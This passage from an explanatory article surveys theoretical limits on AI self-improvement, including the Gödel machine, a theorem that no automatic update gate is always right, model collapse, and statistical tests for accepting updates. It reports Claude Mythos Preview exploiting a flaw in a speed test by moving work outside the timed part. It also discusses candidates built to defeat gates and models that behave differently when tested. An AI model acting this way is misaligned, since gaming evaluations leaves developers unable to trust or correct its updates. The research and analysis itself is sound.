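| Production on Earth | A further 10^5-fold | About 80% |

Davidson and colleagues estimate that using all the sun's energy from space would increase production another billionfold. These are speculative judgements about technologies that nobody has built. The case for chip technology rests partly on history, since each doubling of hardware research and development produced roughly five doublings in computing per dollar. The researchers expect a smaller return in future because AI would supply only the thinking and chips will get closer to physical limits. For production, they reason that doubling the number of robots could double the rate at which new ones are built, but scarce materials could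 weaken that effect.

Knowing how large a gain is possible doesn't help much in predicting when it would arrive. A millionfold improvement in chips takes about 20 doublings, which would need 40 years at two years each or ten years at six months each. Faster design and construction could therefore bring chips to their limit decades sooner without raising that limit. A new type of chip that used far less energy could raise the limit but slow progress at first, if factories had to replace their equipment to make it.

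## Do mathematical proofs set a limit on self-improvement?

Better technology can ease shortages of chips, power and factory time, but no amount of engineering could remove a mathematical limit. Researchers have proved several theorems about self-improving systems. Most of them show only that a system can't be certain of improving, and it could still improve a great deal without that certainty.

### The Gödel machine

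In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with a formal description of its hardware, its surroundings, its goal and its own code. One part of the program works on the task while another searches for a proof that a rewrite would raise the machine's expected score. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the change.

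The proof has to show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search. Suppose the current code would score 100 over the rest of its run and a rewrite would score 110. That rewrite isn't justified if further searching would probably lead to one that scores 120, even after accounting for the delay. Each change is therefore the best available choice, and not only an improvement on the current code, provided the starting description is correct.

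That condition is the main reason the design is impractical. To prove that a new mix of training data would produce a more useful language model, the machine would need axioms describing the data, the training and the people who will use the model. Nobody knows how to write them. The search for a proof can also take more computation than the rewrite saves. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but it hasn't provided these axioms.

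A machine that replaces its own proof system faces another problem. By Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The machine therefore can't show in advance that everything its successor proves from the same axioms will be true. People avoid the problem by assuming something without proof. For example, the proof that the Lean checker con-leche is sound assumes that standard set theory is consistent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests giving a system a working model of itself instead of requiring a full proof.

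*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) contrasts Schmidhuber's design with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code and builds on an archive of its earlier versions. It uses benchmarks instead of proofs, so it lacks the guarantee that Schmidhuber's design offers. Zhang and colleagues, who built it in 2025, reported that it raised its SWE-bench score from 20% to 50% without any change to the underlying language model.

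### Why no gatekeeper is always right

A gatekeeper, or gate, is any automatic procedure that decides whether to accept a proposed update. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

A hypothetical examiner must pass good students and fail bad ones, using a published set of rules. A student works out from the rules what the examiner will decide, then performs badly if the decision is a pass and well if it is a fail, so the examiner is wrong either way.

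Moser and colleagues model the current agent and the proposed update as programs, p and q. A program's true score is 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The gate takes both programs as input and must always reach a decision.

Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let q be a program that runs the gate on (p, q) and outputs 0 if the gate accepts q, or 1 if the gate rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, allows q to use its own code as an input in this way. Because the gate always finishes, q does too.

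| Gate's decision | Output of q | True score of q | The gate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0, the same as p | It accepts a change that is no improvement |
| Reject | 1 | 1, better than p | It rejects a real improvement |

The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as one program can score higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s about what programs can determine about other programs. They also provide a computer-checked version in Lean.

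Easier versions of the gate's job are also impossible. Suppose the gate only has to find one improvement in a list whenever the list contains one. Someone can construct a list whose only promising candidate gets worse if the gate picks it. Random decisions don't help if the gate must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair. If the gate flips 20 coins, for example, an ordinary program could try all 1,048,576 possible sequences of flips and take the majority decision. That program would always be right, which the theorem rules out.

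Hiding the gate's code makes the trick harder, but a candidate that defeats the gate still exists. A system that sees enough accept and reject decisions may also learn to predict them. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person.

A gate can avoid every bad update by rejecting everything, or accept every good one by accepting everything. A Gödel machine also avoids bad updates, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real improvements. A program could eventually list every update the machine would accept by going through all possible proofs. No program can list every real improvement, because confirming that p scores 0 may require confirming that p runs forever. If the machine missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of accepted updates would give a complete list of real improvements, which is impossible.

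The theorem rules out a perfect general-purpose gate, but ordinary gates fail for much simpler reasons. For example, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a speed test by moving work outside the timed part, which didn't require predicting the gate's decision. Fixing such flaws can make a gate much better.

### How time limits restore a solution

The impossibility disappears if the gate checks a finite list of candidates with a fixed time limit for each. It runs every candidate, stops any that reach the limit, and returns the first one that scores higher than the current program. With 1,000 candidates and an hour for each, this takes about 1,000 hours, plus the time needed to generate them. The gate accepts only candidates that raise the time-limited score, and it always finds one if the list contains one.

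The trick no longer works because q would have to run the whole gate within its one-hour limit. The gate takes longer than an hour, so q runs out of time and scores 0. This limit can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate it in advance.

But this guarantee covers only what a program does within the time limit. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that raise the time-limited score while making the program worse. In a version with 20 tasks, the first program solves all of them but too slowly to get any credit. Each update lets the program solve one task fast enough to get credit but leaves it unable to solve another.

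| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

This example involves no attempt to fool the gate, and the updates may even be worthwhile if users need speed. The example matters when the time limit exists only to make testing cheaper, as when a company tests an agent on one-hour tasks but wants it to complete month-long projects. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a larger budget, which would reveal the loss.

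### Training without outside information

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) is about models that train on their own output. An early version claimed to prove that such models inevitably degenerate as the share of outside data shrinks towards zero. The revised version shows that this claim was too strong.

Suppose each new model learns perfectly from a mixture of outside data and the previous model's output:

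new model = a × outside data + (1 − a) × old model

Here a is the share of outside data. Each generation multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a. The table compares two cases in which a shrinks towards zero.

| Generations | Error left with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Error left with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |

The error disappears in the first case because the total of the shares grows without limit. In the second, the total never exceeds about 0.65, so half the original error never disappears. Real models learn from limited samples, so the amount of data per generation must also grow fast enough for the outside data to outweigh random sampling error.

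A narrower conclusion survives. When a model trains only to imitate its predecessor, its average loss is:

average loss = entropy of the old model + distance from the old model to the new one

The first term is fixed and the second is smallest when the two models are identical, so the best possible result is a copy. The loop can improve only if something in it favours better answers over typical ones.

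The outside information a system needs doesn't have to be human text. A chess program can generate all its own games because the rules determine who wins. Zenil also tested a small system that had to infer hidden programs from the sequences they produced. After 14 rounds of training on its own output, it predicted new parts of the sequences with 54% accuracy. Checking randomly chosen predictions against the real sequences raised this to 99%, and letting the system choose informative checks raised it to 100%. All three versions perfectly fitted the evidence they had accepted, so it was impossible to tell from that fit which one had improved.

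Zenil's argument also uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem showing that calculation alone can't add information about the outside world. But calculation can make existing information more useful. For example, a large number already determines its prime factors, but finding them may take enormous work. A closed system could therefore become much better at mathematics without learning new facts about the world.

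Zenil also argues that open-ended improvement requires explicit, testable models of how things work, such as equations or programs, but accepts that a neural network could build and test such models itself. This part of the argument describes what a successful system must do and doesn't prove that language models can't do it.

Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind is more optimistic about closed systems. As Chen and colleagues summarise his argument, a closed system can master any capability if its feedback is informative and matches the goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. Schaul suggests that systems could get suitable feedback and experience by playing language games with one another.

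Schaul's position paper doesn't prove a theorem, and its conditions come close to assuming success. It is hard to know in advance whether feedback matches a goal that nobody can measure. But the conditions help diagnose failures. Majority voting fails the first condition when the majority is wrong, and a model that stops setting itself geometry problems fails the second. Schaul's account is compatible with Zenil's if the builders supply reliable feedback at the start, as they do with the rules of chess.

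### Staying within a computational class

Lu's result concerns which problems a system could ever solve, given unlimited time and memory. Lu assumes that a program carries out every revision, using only a fixed set of outside resources, and proves that the system can then never solve a problem that no program with those resources could solve. This is because one fixed program could simulate the whole history of revisions, including any changes to the revision method. In particular, no self-improving program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

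A program that needs a billion years to solve a problem belongs to the same class as one that needs a second, so a system can improve greatly without leaving its class. Lu gives the example of a system that keeps storing answers so it can retrieve them quickly, and can therefore improve indefinitely within its class. By the same theorem, training on any finite collection of human text also leaves a system in its class, yet such training has plainly made models more capable. Lu says explicitly that the result sets no ceiling on practical progress. It is therefore misleading to interpret a result of this kind, as Chen and colleagues do, as ruling out the "qualitative capability jump" that many accounts of self-improvement assume.

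A related result matters more in practice. If two situations look identical to a system but require different answers, no amount of thinking can make it right in both. For example, a system can't deduce a person's private goal if every observation fits two different goals. But a single truthful message from that person can reveal which one they have, so this limit doesn't imply that people must stay involved forever.

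Restrictions on what a system can change also set limits, as they did in Lu's program-repair experiment. In a version with four inputs, one operation combines the first pair, another combines the second pair, and a final operation combines the two results. The system may change the first two operations to AND, OR or XOR, but the final one is fixed as AND. The goal is to output 1 when both inputs in either pair are 1. For the input 1, 1, 0, 0, the second pair gives 0 under any permitted operation, so the final AND wrongly gives 0. No search method can find a correct program under this restriction, but one exists if the system may also change the final AND to OR.

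*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) presents a more general argument that gains must eventually shrink if the set of changes a system can reach stays fixed and quality has a maximum. To avoid this, both the set of reachable changes and the tests have to keep expanding. The set may grow even if a model's weights stay fixed, because an agent may be able to write itself new tools. The theorem doesn't establish when the slowdown would begin, and even a fixed set could be large enough to allow decades of progress.

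### Can a system certify that it is general?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) considers whether a system could verify that it, or its successor, has artificial general intelligence (AGI). Majumdar defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, learning and robustness, for a stated range of tasks and a limited budget. Because the definition concerns behaviour, Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no program can correctly decide whether every agent meets it. Majumdar argues that plans for self-improvement that rely on such certification are "ill-posed".

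The proof has a gap, because Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents have fixed budgets. If there are finitely many tasks and each has a time limit, a program can test an agent on all of them. With infinitely many tasks, certainty may be impossible, but a random sample can still be used to estimate the agent's success rate. If an agent succeeds on 97% of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, its true success rate is probably between about 96% and 98%. Self-improvement also doesn't require certifying that an agent is general, because a developer only needs evidence that the successor is better at the work that matters.

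Any measurement of generality does apply only to the range of tasks sampled, which is a more modest conclusion. Suppose the standard is success on 95% of tasks and an agent always fails at one kind. If that kind grows to more than 5% of the work, the agent no longer meets the standard. Majumdar says arbitrarily small changes in the tasks can have this effect, but the proof requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate.

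### Replacing proof with statistical tests

Developers don't need certainty if they can measure and control the risk of error. In Lu's experiments on when an agent can stop relying on a teacher, one method requires a trained system to answer 252 fresh questions without a mistake before it works alone. A system with a true error rate above 2% would have less than a 0.63% chance of passing. Even with eight attempts, the chance of wrongly accepting such a system would be at most 5%.

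In the hardest setting, where some of the information needed for certainty rarely appeared, this statistical method let the agent work alone in 91% of trials. A method that required logical certainty did so in only 5%. The statistical method needed about 20 times as many labelled examples, but in these trials it never accepted an agent with an error rate above 2%. A third method, which used prior knowledge of the problem's structure, reached certainty every time with an average of 12 examples. Proof can therefore require fewer examples when people understand a problem well.

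The same arithmetic can cover an unlimited series of updates. A developer could allow a 2.5% risk of wrongly accepting the first update and 1.25% for the second, halving the risk each time so that the total never exceeds 5%. For a maximum error rate of 2%, the first update would need 183 correct answers in a row and each later one about 34 more than the last. The hundredth would need about 3,580, which is a lot of testing but still possible.

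These guarantees require fresh test questions that resemble real use. Lu's paper on verification adds a separate allowance for differences between testing and deployment, and developers have to justify that allowance with other evidence. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them would make the allowance hard to estimate. The gatekeeper theorem describes an extreme form of this problem, in which a candidate's behaviour depends on the gate's decision.

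Chen and colleagues observe that none of the impossibility results they surveyed limits how much AI could achieve by improving against fixed measures under human direction. People can change the assumptions behind the theorems by adding new data, replacing a misleading test or giving a system new tools. An autonomous system could do some of this too, if it could run experiments and get reliable results.

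Accepting occasional errors makes sense only if developers can detect and reverse them. If each update had a 0.1% chance of causing permanent damage, the chance of at least one such failure over 1,000 updates would be about 63%. Statistical tests can reduce that risk only for faults they can reveal. Developers would have good reason to want a guarantee before making an irreversible update, but no automatic check can provide that guarantee for every possible program without rejecting some real improvements.
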